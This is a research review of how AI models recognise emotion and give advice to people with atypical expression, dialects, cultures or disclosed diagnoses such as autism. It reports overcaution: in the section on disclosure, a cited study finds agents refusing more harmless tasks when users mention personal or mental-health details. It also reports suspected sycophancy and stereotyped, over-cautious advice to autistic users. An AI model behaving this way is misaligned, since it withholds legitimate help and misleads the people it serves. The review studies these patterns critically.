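Hypomimia, or reduced facial expression, can make a face look neutral or ambiguous, and Microsoft's service and the newer models showed racial gaps on such faces. A Black person with Parkinson's disease might therefore be misread because of both reduced expression and race. This is an inference, since neither Rhue nor Khan and Stinson tested people with Parkinson's.

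### Voices

Suppose the customer whose father died has dysarthria after a stroke and phones the company instead of typing. In *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023) recorded 39 Mandarin speakers with dysarthria after a stroke and 29 without it, saying sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral ways. From audio alone, software identified the emotion with 60% accuracy for the speakers with dysarthria and 78% for those without it. Guessing would give about 25%.

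Zhu and colleagues appear to have trained separate classifiers for the two groups. If so, training on typical voices doesn't explain the gap, because the patients' classifier was trained on patients' voices and still did worse. Dysarthria may remove some of the vocal cues to emotion, or patients may differ from one another more than other speakers do. A commercial system trained only on typical speech might well score below 60%, but this experiment didn't include one.

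The speakers were also performing. They watched clips meant to evoke each emotion, drew on their own memories, and could repeat a line until they were satisfied. They may have felt some of the emotion, but a bereaved caller trying to get through a chore sounds different from someone trying to sound sad. The researchers recruited only patients who could express emotion at least moderately, which excluded the people who might be hardest to read.

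A system that misses emotional signals from these same patients could overlook depression. Those with severe dysarthria averaged 2.92 on the depression scale of a symptom questionnaire, against 1.39 in the comparison group. Their speech was also the hardest to understand. Listeners found 67.3% of it completely intelligible, compared with 93.8% for speakers without dysarthria.

### Newer models

Most of these accuracy figures come from specialised classifiers tested before 2025. None comes from a general-purpose conversational model that takes in sound or images. Researchers have recently tested such models on dysarthric speech, but for transcription, which is easier to score because it has a definite right answer.

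Transcription of dysarthric speech has improved. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) notes that error rates in earlier research often exceeded 30% of words for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) found error rates of 13% to 14% for the best systems on 11,218 recordings, though errors still rose sharply with severity. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these recordings differ from those in the earlier research.

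Moure and colleagues also gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and clinicians' descriptions of their speech. For most of the models, this either made little difference to the transcripts or made them worse. In follow-up tests on two models, random text of the same length did almost as much harm as the clinical details, so the models were probably not using the clinical information. Further training on dysarthric speech worked much better, cutting one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in its training data.

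Better transcripts should help a system that judges emotion from a caller's words, but its ability to judge emotion from the caller's voice needs a separate test. A developer could record people with dysarthria in real conversations, ask them afterwards what they had felt, and compare their answers with the system's.

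## How well do language models read emotion in unfamiliar ways of writing?

A typed message has no facial or speech differences for a machine to misread, but people also differ in how they put feelings into words. The best evidence that models misread unfamiliar writing concerns African American Vernacular English. There is much less evidence about autistic writers, and most of it measures something other than emotion.

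### Autistic writing

Some autistic people say that others mistake their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe an autistic professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. To test whether software makes this mistake, they collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums about autism and the rest from 12 general forums with similar first-person stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. After adjusting for length and several features of style, they found that the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for posts from the autism forums.

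The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts on the autism forums were shorter on average. So in a second experiment, Chambers and Kelley kept only the 33,216 posts longer than 300 words and cut each to 300. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others, and the adjusted odds of being flagged were about 50% higher for the autism forum posts. If people wrote all of these posts, the difference amounts to five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts.

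Such errors are usually explained by low perplexity (a model finds the next word easy to predict) and low burstiness (sentences vary little in length), which are typical of AI-generated text. But the posts from the autism forums scored about the same as the others on both measures, or slightly higher, so that explanation doesn't fit. The cause could be the subject matter. Chambers and Kelley removed posts that mentioned autism from the general group, so the two groups differed in topic as well as in who was writing. They suspect that the true gap is larger than they found, because some autistic people post in general forums and some non-autistic people post in the autism forums. That follows only if autistic style, rather than topic, caused the gap.

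Detectors have done far worse with people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Revising the essays with AI lowered the figure to 11.6%. Low perplexity is a more plausible cause here, since researchers have found it in non-native writing. Newer detectors may do better.

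Another experiment tested whether models understand how autistic people talk about autism. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four small open models judge whether each of 2,121 sentences was ableist towards autistic people, and explain each judgment in under five words. The models often labelled sentences ableist because they contained "aspie" or "autie", even when autistic writers were using the words for themselves. They usually labelled sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness" as not ableist, even when given 58 examples in which human annotators had marked such language as ableist.

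Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on keywords, while human annotators consider who is speaking and why. The labels are better evidence for this conclusion than the explanations, which were limited to five words, because that limit would make almost any reasoning look like keyword matching. The models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were small compared with those behind the leading chatbots, and larger models may handle context better.

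Neither study measures how well a model reads emotion. A detector estimates whether a person wrote the text, and an ableism classifier classifies sentences as prejudiced or not. Errors in either task can harm autistic writers, but a model could make them and still recognise that a writer is sad.

A more direct test would use blunt messages. Suppose an autistic user writes to a chatbot, "Your last answer was wrong. Fix it." The user may be angry, or may just be reporting a mistake. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites earlier research in which autistic people described harsh reactions on public forums from readers who mistook their directness for rudeness. A model trained on such readers' judgements could learn to classify blunt messages as angry. But researchers do not appear to have compared models' interpretations of blunt messages with what their autistic writers felt. *Are we writing an advice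 column for Spock here?* (2026) covers a separate problem, stereotypes in models' advice to autistic users.

### A dialect misread as anger

Researchers have run something close to this test on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "they be late" means they are habitually late. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) scored 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 for how strongly they showed features of AAVE. Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 of them. For tweets with many AAVE features, the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect.

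Among tweets that annotators had not labelled angry, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, labelled 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE as angry. In models based on GPT, the false positive rate for anger was also more than twice as high for AAVE as for General American English.

Different people labelled the two sets of tweets, which could have created a gap by itself. But the AAVE speakers generally saw more emotion in the tweets, including anger, than other annotators did, which would tend to reduce the number of false alarms. Swearing seems to explain part of the gap. Both the models and the annotators who do not speak AAVE gave it more weight than the AAVE speakers did.

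Dorn and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators cannot speak for everyone who uses a dialect. The labels still record what readers perceived, but the annotators are better placed than outsiders to tell an insult from a joke. According to Dorn and colleagues, white readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, but it often signals banter among African Americans.

These small errors can add up when someone uses a classifier to measure a city's mood. Across Los Angeles, predicted anger was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (r = 0.27). Nobody labelled all the tweets, so the correlation could reflect real anger, misreading, or both. Still, given the 60% false positive rate, a public agency would be unwise to rely on such predictions without checking them.

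### Depression that the words don't reveal

A model can also miss distress because it relies on signs that only some people show. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half white, matched on age and gender. Participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, so the study compares their writing with their own account of how they were doing.

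Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". Rai and colleagues found this link among white participants but not among Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as white participants' did, so a lack of variation does not explain the missing link. Words about being an outsider or being worthless were also linked to depression only among white participants.

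The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from the posts. They trained one on each group, with similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups. The results are correlations between predicted and reported scores:

| Training posts | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants' | 0.204 | 0.126 |

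The squared correlation, which is the share of variation that the predictions account for, is about 15% in the best case and less than 2% for Black participants, whichever posts the model was trained on. If the only problem had been too few Black people in the training data, training on Black participants' posts should have helped. It didn't, so the problem looks more like one of validity than of coverage, meaning that these models detected little in the posts that was related to depression.

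Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects to the first suggestion because Facebook posts are public, and people who face both racism and the stigma of mental illness may have good reason to share their distress only in private conversations. De Freitas adds that newer language models were trained on far more text, and that Black Americans differ greatly from one another.

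The objection about public posts is convincing, so the result should not be generalised to everything Black people write. But although the objection gives a reason to expect better performance in private chats, it doesn't show that performance is better there. De Freitas also reports that many apps respond less appropriately to mental health problems when users express them vaguely. Greater privacy would not help someone if the system still failed to recognise how they describe distress.

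### Fluent in the language, wrong about the feeling

Cultures have different display rules and idioms of distress, so a model can write fluent Japanese and still misjudge how a Japanese person would react to something. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

Havaldar and colleagues began with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Words with related meanings usually get similar numbers, so "joy" should be nearer to "delight" than to "grief". They measured the distances among 271 emotion terms in each language and compared the patterns with those in English, where a score of 1 would mean that the patterns were identical. In models trained on one language each, Japanese scored 0.055, Chinese 0.213 and Spanish 0.222. In a single model trained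 on many languages, Japanese scored 0.485, Chinese 0.437 and Spanish 0.628.

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards the English pattern. That may be right, but the single-language models were also trained on different texts, which could explain some of the original differences.

They also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 19 questions about how a person would feel in situations where cultures tend to differ. Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated how closely the answers matched what they would expect from a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers were rated less appropriate when the question was in that language than when it was in English with a note such as "You live in Japan." When asked how someone would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 predicted nervousness in English but fun and excitement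 in Japanese. The Japanese question used *taiketsu*, which can also mean a contest, so GPT-4 may have been describing a game because of the translation, rather than because it lacked knowledge of Japanese culture.

Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, built a larger test. It has 400 questions, such as how you would feel if you did not tip a waiter, in English, Arabic, German, Amharic, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people from each of six countries answered every question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or "neutral", and the majority's choice counted as correct. GPT-4 was right this often when the question named the country:

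| Country | Question in English | Question in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | (same) |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% (Arabic) |
| Germany | 51% | 50% (German) |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% (Amharic) |
| India | 40% | 40% (Hindi) |
| Mexico | 64% | 65% (Spanish) |

The drop in Amharic is large, and it would affect people who can write in no other language. The German figures need more careful interpretation because the correct answer was "neutral" on 87% of the questions. A program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten all 11 models tested. GPT-4 got half of the German questions wrong. Even if it missed all of the 13% with other answers, it must have predicted an emotion on at least 37% of all the German questions when most Germans reported none. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish reading too much emotion into a situation from confusing anger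 with guilt.

Telling a model the user's country probably doesn't help much. Belay and colleagues report that doing so raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points, but their tables show 41% without the country and 40% with it. For questions in English, the tables show gains of zero to six points.

A newer and harder test, *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), covers models from 2025. It asked 17 models to choose among 14 emotions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. One example is a scene with white lanterns, which may suggest mourning in East Asia and calm or festivity elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average score, 47.3%, on the 1,166 written scenarios in each language. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 61.8% in English but 29.6% in Japanese.

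These scores probably understate how well the models do on ordinary situations, because Dai and colleagues deliberately kept scenarios where they expected reactions to differ between cultures. They also found that prompting in the local language could lower scores. When Gemma 3 27B had to match Japanese annotators, it scored 30.5% with Japanese prompts and 44.1% with English ones.

Both benchmarks test whether a model can predict how most people in a country would feel about an imagined event, so a model could score 100% and still misread every Mexican user who feels differently from most Mexicans.

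### Support in another language

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries for *From Chatbots to Confidants*. Depending on the country, between 20% and 59% already used language models for emotional support. The survey did not include the countries where the benchmarks above suggest that models do worst.

*SPLIT* (2026) compares the support that models offer in English and Ukrainian, including in crises. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were less empathetic and phrased their replies less naturally in Ukrainian, while DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in both languages. The paper concludes that "producing Ukrainian text is not equivalent to producing Ukrainian emotional support". DeepSeek-V3's result suggests that the decline is avoidable.

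A conversation also gives a model more information than a single question does. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates users from 10 regions of East and Southeast Asia who want practical help. The 18 models tested had to work out the relevant customs from partial information over several turns. Further training on 27,860 good conversations improved the help that models gave. Because the users were simulated and most tasks were not about feelings, this is only indirect evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar way of expressing distress during a conversation.

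### A heavy chest after a quarrel

If a user writes, "Since the quarrel with my brother my chest is heavy and I can't eat," a model could take this as a report of physical symptoms, an idiom of distress, or both.

A purely medical reply would list possible heart and stomach problems and recommend seeing a doctor. It would be right to take the heaviness in the chest seriously, since it can be a sign of a heart attack, even in someone who has a reason to be upset. But the reply would leave out the quarrel with the brother, which the user mentioned first and may have been trying to talk about.

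A purely psychological reply would tell the user that they sound depressed or anxious. This might be correct, but it could delay urgent treatment or impose a label that the user was avoiding. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, describe the most widely accepted explanation for bodily complaints of depression in East Asia, which is that describing distress in physical terms is a safer way to ask for help where mental illness carries a heavy stigma.

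A reply that keeps both possibilities open might be: "I'm sorry about the quarrel. Is your chest heavy right now? If it is, or if you have pain, sweating or trouble breathing, please call emergency services. If the heaviness has passed, it's still worth seeing a doctor soon. What has it been like since the two of you argued?" The question about the chest comes first because a heart attack needs immediate treatment. The last question lets the user talk about their body, their brother or their mood, in whatever words they like.

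The user's next message may make the cause clearer. If the heaviness comes on when the user climbs stairs, a heart problem becomes more likely. If it comes on whenever the brother calls, distress becomes more likely, although the user should still get the chest checked. The model can be useful without identifying the cause, and the user may well have both a heart problem and a painful quarrel.

Some models may be poorly prepared to recognize the emotion in such a message. Sakai and colleagues had five models choose from a list of 14 symptoms for an imagined person with depression who was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. Whatever the nationality, the models mostly chose tiredness, depressed mood and loss of interest. In English, they chose a change in weight or appetite at only 6% of the maximum possible rate, compared with 62% for tiredness. A heavy chest was not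 on the list. The researchers did not test how the models interpret a user's message, but a model that rarely associates depression with appetite could easily overlook the connection here.

The study's main question was whether models would choose more bodily symptoms for the Asian nationalities, as clinical research would predict. With English prompts, they clearly did so in only 3 of 30 settings. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the models closer to the expected pattern in 15 of 30 settings, about what chance would produce.

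### Guessing a style from a name

Overcorrecting would be easy. Sakai and colleagues suggest that mental health chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological symptoms for users from Western ones. Their test gives a model only a nationality to go on, so a model could score highly by stereotyping in a similar way.

Even large clinical differences between groups can make poor rules for individuals. Sakai and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of white Australian patients. A system that predicted bodily complaints for every Malaysian Chinese patient would be wrong about 40% of them, and one that never predicted them for white Australians would be wrong about 13%. The pattern also depends on how clinicians ask, since interviews and questionnaires give different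 results.

A name or a language is an even weaker clue than a nationality. A surname may come from a spouse or a great-grandparent. As Havaldar and colleagues point out, people speak Spanish in many countries with different customs. Customs also vary within each country. Many African Americans do not speak AAVE, and its features are also used by some people who are not African American.

What users write is usually better evidence of how they feel than assumptions based on their names. If someone named Mei Ling writes, "I've been depressed since the quarrel", a chatbot that starts asking about stomach aches because of the name has ignored a direct statement of feeling.

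## What changes when a user discloses a diagnosis?

A system doesn't have to guess how someone expresses emotion if the user explains it. Disclosure means telling the system about a diagnosis, disability or background, such as by writing "I'm autistic" before asking for advice. In the made-up example of 1,000 users, disclosure would help the model identify who has an atypical style, but not which of those users were distressed. Naming a diagnosis might also lead the model to draw on everything else it has learned to associate with the word.

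### What models say about autism

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared how accurately people and AI models judge statements about autism. In May 2025, 178 people in Spain and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini (exact versions not reported) were given 28 statements, of which 18 were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts. The paper reports an error rate of 36.2% for people and 44.8% for the models, and concludes that models perpetuate myths more than people do.

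That conclusion is shaky. The paper lists how many people agreed with each statement, and averaging those figures gives an error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%. It has no such list for the models, so readers can't check the 44.8%. The researchers also scored people and models differently. A person who rated a myth 3 out of 5 counted as not believing it, but the models' answers were turned into percentages of agreement, so a hedged answer may have counted as partly wrong. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel add that the models did worst on myths about autistic people's social and emotional lives, and better on widely debunked myths, such as the idea that screens cause autism. This is plausible, but readers can't check it without the models' results for each statement.

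In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) looked for assumptions that a questionnaire might miss. They had GPT-4o mini play four college students working on a group assignment, one of them labelled autistic. They ran the simulation 120 times, giving each character the label in a quarter of the runs, and questioned the characters after each conversation.

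Non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of those with a non-autistic partner. When asked about difficulties caused by the other person's neurotype, autistic characters reported them 76% of the time and non-autistic characters 35%. The explanations repeatedly described the autistic student as needing patience, reassurance and help from the others. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

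The explanations support this conclusion better than the percentages do. Milton's own account of double empathy holds that autistic people experience these misunderstandings far more often than non-autistic people, so a model could give autistic characters more difficulties without treating them as deficient. Several questions also asked directly whether autism had made a difference, which encourages a "yes" answer. A model that writes a clichéd autistic character might still give an autistic user good advice.

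### An audit of advice

The most detailed evidence about advice comes from *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, an audit that Caleb Wohn, Buse Çarık and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. In *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026), Wohn, who is autistic, says that when he was growing up it would have been tempting to seek advice from something that seemed objective. He wanted to know how the answers would change for a child who disclosed autism and knew nothing about how AI works.

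The researchers took 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier work, such as that they have poor social skills or are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unemotional or uninterested in romance. They wrote a dilemma for each, in the form "Should I do A or B?" For "introverted", the user is drained after a long day and unsure whether to join coworkers for drinks. For "unemotional", the user could either comfort a classmate who is worried about an exam or help them study. Six models then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which made 120 per stereotype.

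Next, the researchers checked whether the trait each dilemma was meant to test affected the models' advice. They had the user state the trait outright ("I'm introverted") or its opposite ("I'm extroverted"). If a model gave the same advice either way, the dilemma could not show whether the model assumed that autistic people have the trait. The advice differed significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

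Only then did they test disclosure, comparing answers to prompts that included a phrase such as "I am autistic" with answers to prompts that had no such statement. Each model answered each dilemma ten times in each of the four conditions, for about 345,000 responses in all. The researchers measured the effect of disclosure as a gap:

gap = |P(with disclosure) − P(without disclosure)| / the larger of the two

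Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining a social invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers (74.3%) when the user disclosed a diagnosis and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5%) when the user did not. The relative gap, (74.3 − 15.5) / 74.3, is 0.79, the largest in the audit.

The formula has some odd properties. A rise from 5% to 10% scores 0.5, the same as a rise from 40% to 80%. The score also depends on which option the researcher counts. If they had counted how often Haiku recommended joining the coworkers, the same change in advice would have scored 0.70. The raw percentages are easier to interpret. This table gives the share of answers that recommended declining an invitation:

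| Model | No statement | "I'm introverted" | "I'm autistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.7% | 40.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 54.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6% | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% |

(The middle and right-hand columns each combine five wordings, such as "shy" and "reserved" for introversion.)

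Being introverted is directly relevant to whether someone would enjoy an evening out, while being autistic is less so because autistic people differ in how much they like company. Yet disclosing an autism diagnosis changed the advice more than disclosing introversion did in five of the six models, and by the same amount in the sixth.

Disclosure shifted advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. Most of the large shifts were towards caution or familiarity. When the choice was between a favourite and something new, DeepSeek-V3 recommended the favourite 20% of the time without disclosure and 73% with it. Disclosure also raised how often Llama 4 Scout advised staying home instead of going on a date, from 49% to 69%. It made little difference to advice on dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or meanness.

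The stereotype most relevant to emotional expression, that autistic people are unemotional, had a strong effect on only two models. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended comforting the upset person in 60% of answers when the user did not disclose autism and in 39% when the user did. DeepSeek-V3's figure fell from 69% to 57%. These models would more often have advised a user who disclosed autism and wanted to comfort a friend to fix the friend's problem instead.

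The significance tests treat all 1,200 answers as independent, although they are repeated answers to the same 120 dilemmas. Some of the smaller effects may therefore be less certain than they appear, but this is not a serious worry for a change as large as the one from 15.5% to 74.3%.

### Stereotype or general caution?

The researchers' last step gives reason to doubt that the models treat "autistic" only as a substitute for a stereotyped trait such as "introverted". For each model and stereotype, they checked whether the dilemmas where stating the trait changed the advice most were also those where disclosing autism changed it most. If the models were only making that substitution, the two effects should be correlated across dilemmas.

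Sometimes they did. The correlation was 0.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the "obsessive" dilemmas and 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the "introverted" ones. But each model's average correlation across the 12 stereotypes was low, from 0.01 for Qwen3 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3. Noise could be part of the reason, since ten answers per condition give only a rough estimate of the effect on any one dilemma, which pulls correlations towards zero.

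Noise doesn't explain the results on the "dangerous" dilemmas, which ask whether to confront someone, such as a stranger who bumped into the user. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 advised confrontation more often for users who called themselves dangerous, or something similar, than for users who called themselves calm. They advised it less often for users who disclosed autism than for users who disclosed nothing. If the models had treated autistic users as dangerous, they should have advised confrontation more often. A better guess is that they treated autistic users as people who should avoid stress. Wohn and colleagues also suggest sycophancy, meaning that the models may recommend what they predict an autistic user wants to hear.

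A developer could train a model to stop associating autism with introversion or danger and find that it still steers autistic users towards the safer option.

Any personal detail, not just a diagnosis, might make a model more cautious. The researchers could not rule this out because they compared disclosing autism with disclosing nothing, but not with an irrelevant statement such as "I'm left-handed". Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found signs of this effect when testing how often AI agents refused harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them when the prompt had no personal details, 38.1% when the user added a bland description of their job and hobbies, and 46.0% when that description also mentioned a mental health condition. More than half of the increase came with the bland description. The extra effect of mentioning a mental health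 condition was modest across models and not always statistically reliable.

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) raises a similar problem about text that models write in the voice of an autistic person. The distortions may come from the persona or from the act of rewriting. In the advice audit, at least, the effect of adding any personal statement can't explain all the results, because "I'm extroverted" made all six models less likely to recommend declining an invitation.

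### Affirming or infantilizing

There is no correct percentage of invitations for autistic people to decline, so the audit alone can't establish that the advice was bad. The researchers therefore interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65, and showed them charts of the results and pairs of replies written with and without disclosure.

The interviewees disagreed about cautious advice. One was furious about advice not to ask someone out and worried about its effect on the person who received it, while another thought the same advice made some sense. One appreciated the caution and did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout." Another said, "It's not helping you be you." Some found the caution helpful in one situation and patronising in another. The paper takes its title from an interviewee's reaction to a reply so cold that it seemed written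 for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*.

They had fewer complaints about style. Several liked that the replies to users who disclosed autism were more specific and suggested concrete actions, though some found it condescending to assume that an autistic user needs extra help. These impressions come from a few examples the researchers picked by hand.

Eugenia Rho, who led the research group, told Petrova, "One user's bias could be another user's personalization." This is true of any single answer. If a tired autistic user asks whether to skip the drinks, "yes, rest" may be good advice. A model is harder to defend if it gives this answer mainly because of the diagnosis, when it could have asked whether the user enjoys these evenings or has been missing their friends.

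At Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates, someone who got one such invitation a week and always followed the advice would decline about 8 invitations a year if they didn't disclose autism and about 39 if they did. Each answer might look reasonable on its own, so the user could easily miss the pattern.

The models' explanations can make the pattern even harder to see. Some interviewees assumed from the charts that a model's reasoning was condescending, then judged it more kindly after reading its explanation, which was about the autistic person's comfort. But a considerate explanation of one answer doesn't show how often the model gives the same answer to other people with that diagnosis.

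The experiment was artificial because the models had to choose between two options and could not answer by weighing both or asking a question. Real users can also describe their situation in far more detail than "I am autistic". A real conversation might reduce the effect of disclosure by giving the model more information, or it might repeat the effect at every turn.

### What about newer models?

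All six models in the audit are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have published a replication on current ones. So the 74.3% figure describes one model's behavior and is not an estimate of what a user would encounter today.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that newer models still change their advice according to who is asking. It describes an audit that gave 41 models the same clinical information, framed for clinicians, caregivers or patients. The mental health support the models recommended depended on who was asking and how the question was framed, across developers and generations of models. Some of that variation is desirable, since a clinician and a patient can use different advice. The audit did not test autism disclosure.

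Gupta and Buryi's *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) tested newer models more directly, though on a different question. Its benchmark, NDBench, contains 576 replies from GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 24 prompts covering planning, technical explanations, distress, and requests for help appearing normal. The researchers ran each prompt with four invented user profiles: one with ADHD, one autistic, one dyslexic, and one both autistic and with ADHD.

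Each prompt ran under three conditions. In the first, the model got no background. In the second, the system prompt (instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation) contained the user's profile. In the third, the system prompt also contained four instructions: structure the answer, break tasks into steps, acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and don't advise the user to mask or "seem normal".

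Two other AI models scored how far each reply encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. Lower scores mean less encouragement:

| Model | No background | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone barely changed the scores, but adding the instructions cut them by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. (Elsewhere the paper gives final scores of 0.29 and 0.40, which would make both reductions nearly 50%.) With the profile, replies had about 1.6 more headings each and far fewer words like "maybe" and "perhaps". So the models used the profile, but they did not infer from it that the user might not want to mask.

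Besides the diagnosis, the profile listed traits, preferred formats and the coaching tone the user wanted. This makes it harder to say what caused the changes in format, since the model may have been following the stated preferences. It also makes it more striking that even a fairly detailed description of the user had almost no effect on the masking scores.

It is less surprising that the instructions worked, because one of them was not to recommend masking, and the score measured whether the models recommended it. The result still gives developers some evidence that the instruction is necessary. But no condition included the instructions without the profile, so the experiment can't show whether the models needed information about the user's neurotype at all.

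In one prompt, an employee whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. With no background, both models gave practical advice on how to behave in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the goal of acting normal and suggested ways to work out what the boss meant. The second kind of reply scores better, but the score doesn't show whether it serves a user who has deliberately asked for help fitting in, and no neurodivergent people rated the replies.

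NDBench also can't settle whether newer models stereotype autistic users. The researchers measured agreement between the two AI judges using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and set a minimum of 0.67. The masking scores passed, with 0.835 in the paper's text and 0.808 in its table. So did the scores for how well a reply acknowledged the user's experience, at 0.735 or 0.700. The other four measures fell far below the minimum, at 0.01 for pathologizing, −0.01 for refusal, −0.03 for stereotyping and −0.70 for infantilization.

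Gupta and Buryi suggest that these harms were too rare for the judges to detect consistently, and that this counts against the idea that models are broadly patronising. They may be right about stereotyping, where alpha was near zero, because that can happen when almost every reply gets the same score. But the alpha of −0.70 for infantilization means that the judges disagreed far more than chance would predict, perhaps because one regularly saw it where the other saw none. This disagreement is a poor basis for concluding that infantilization was rare. The judges also came from the same class as the models under test and may share their blind spots.

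### Naming a need instead of a diagnosis

None of these studies tested whether disclosure helps a model understand what a user feels, which may be the main reason for someone with atypical expression to disclose. The diagnosis alone would probably help only a little, because autistic people vary too much for a model to infer from "I'm autistic" how to interpret a flat message. A model can learn that from a statement like "I write like this even when I'm very upset," which doesn't reveal a diagnosis.

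Many disabled people already disclose by giving an assistant instructions. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use chatbots or used to. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. For example, one blind participant asks for answers without stray asterisks. Only one of the 12 listed autism or another form of neurodivergence, so the interviews are better evidence about disclosure in general than about autism.

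Participants named a diagnosis when they had a medical question, or when they expected it to save them from listing all its consequences. Naming it didn't always spare them the explanation. One participant, who has spinal muscular atrophy and cannot stand, named the condition and still got a warning not to stand up too quickly. Another told an assistant about having muscular dystrophy, and when they later mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk.

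Several autistic interviewees in the advice audit also preferred to describe relevant traits. This could help with the problem the audit found. A user who writes "I like my coworkers, but loud bars exhaust me" gives the model a reason to suggest going for an hour or proposing a quieter place. Describing traits takes more effort than naming a diagnosis, though, and requires the user to know their needs. That may be difficult for someone with alexithymia, or for someone asking for advice because they can't work out what is wrong.

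Explaining a need doesn't guarantee a good answer. In a study by Taheri and colleagues, a participant with an anxiety disorder asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their access needs. ChatGPT replied that they should learn to handle feedback better.

### Who receives the disclosure?

Telling a chatbot about a disability also means telling the company that runs it. Taheri and colleagues found that participants' willingness to disclose depended on whether they were thinking of the chatbot or the company. Six of the 12 found it easier to tell an assistant than a person, mainly because they expected no judgement. One would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled trips after learning that the passenger was blind. Three others thought mainly about the company storing their data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted.

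The second group's caution is reasonable because users can do little to check what happens to the information. One participant had written a disability into an assistant's settings. When the company behind one of the assistants they used later rejected them quickly for an internship, they wondered whether someone there had read their chats. This was only a suspicion, but disclosing to a chatbot can leave users with such doubts.

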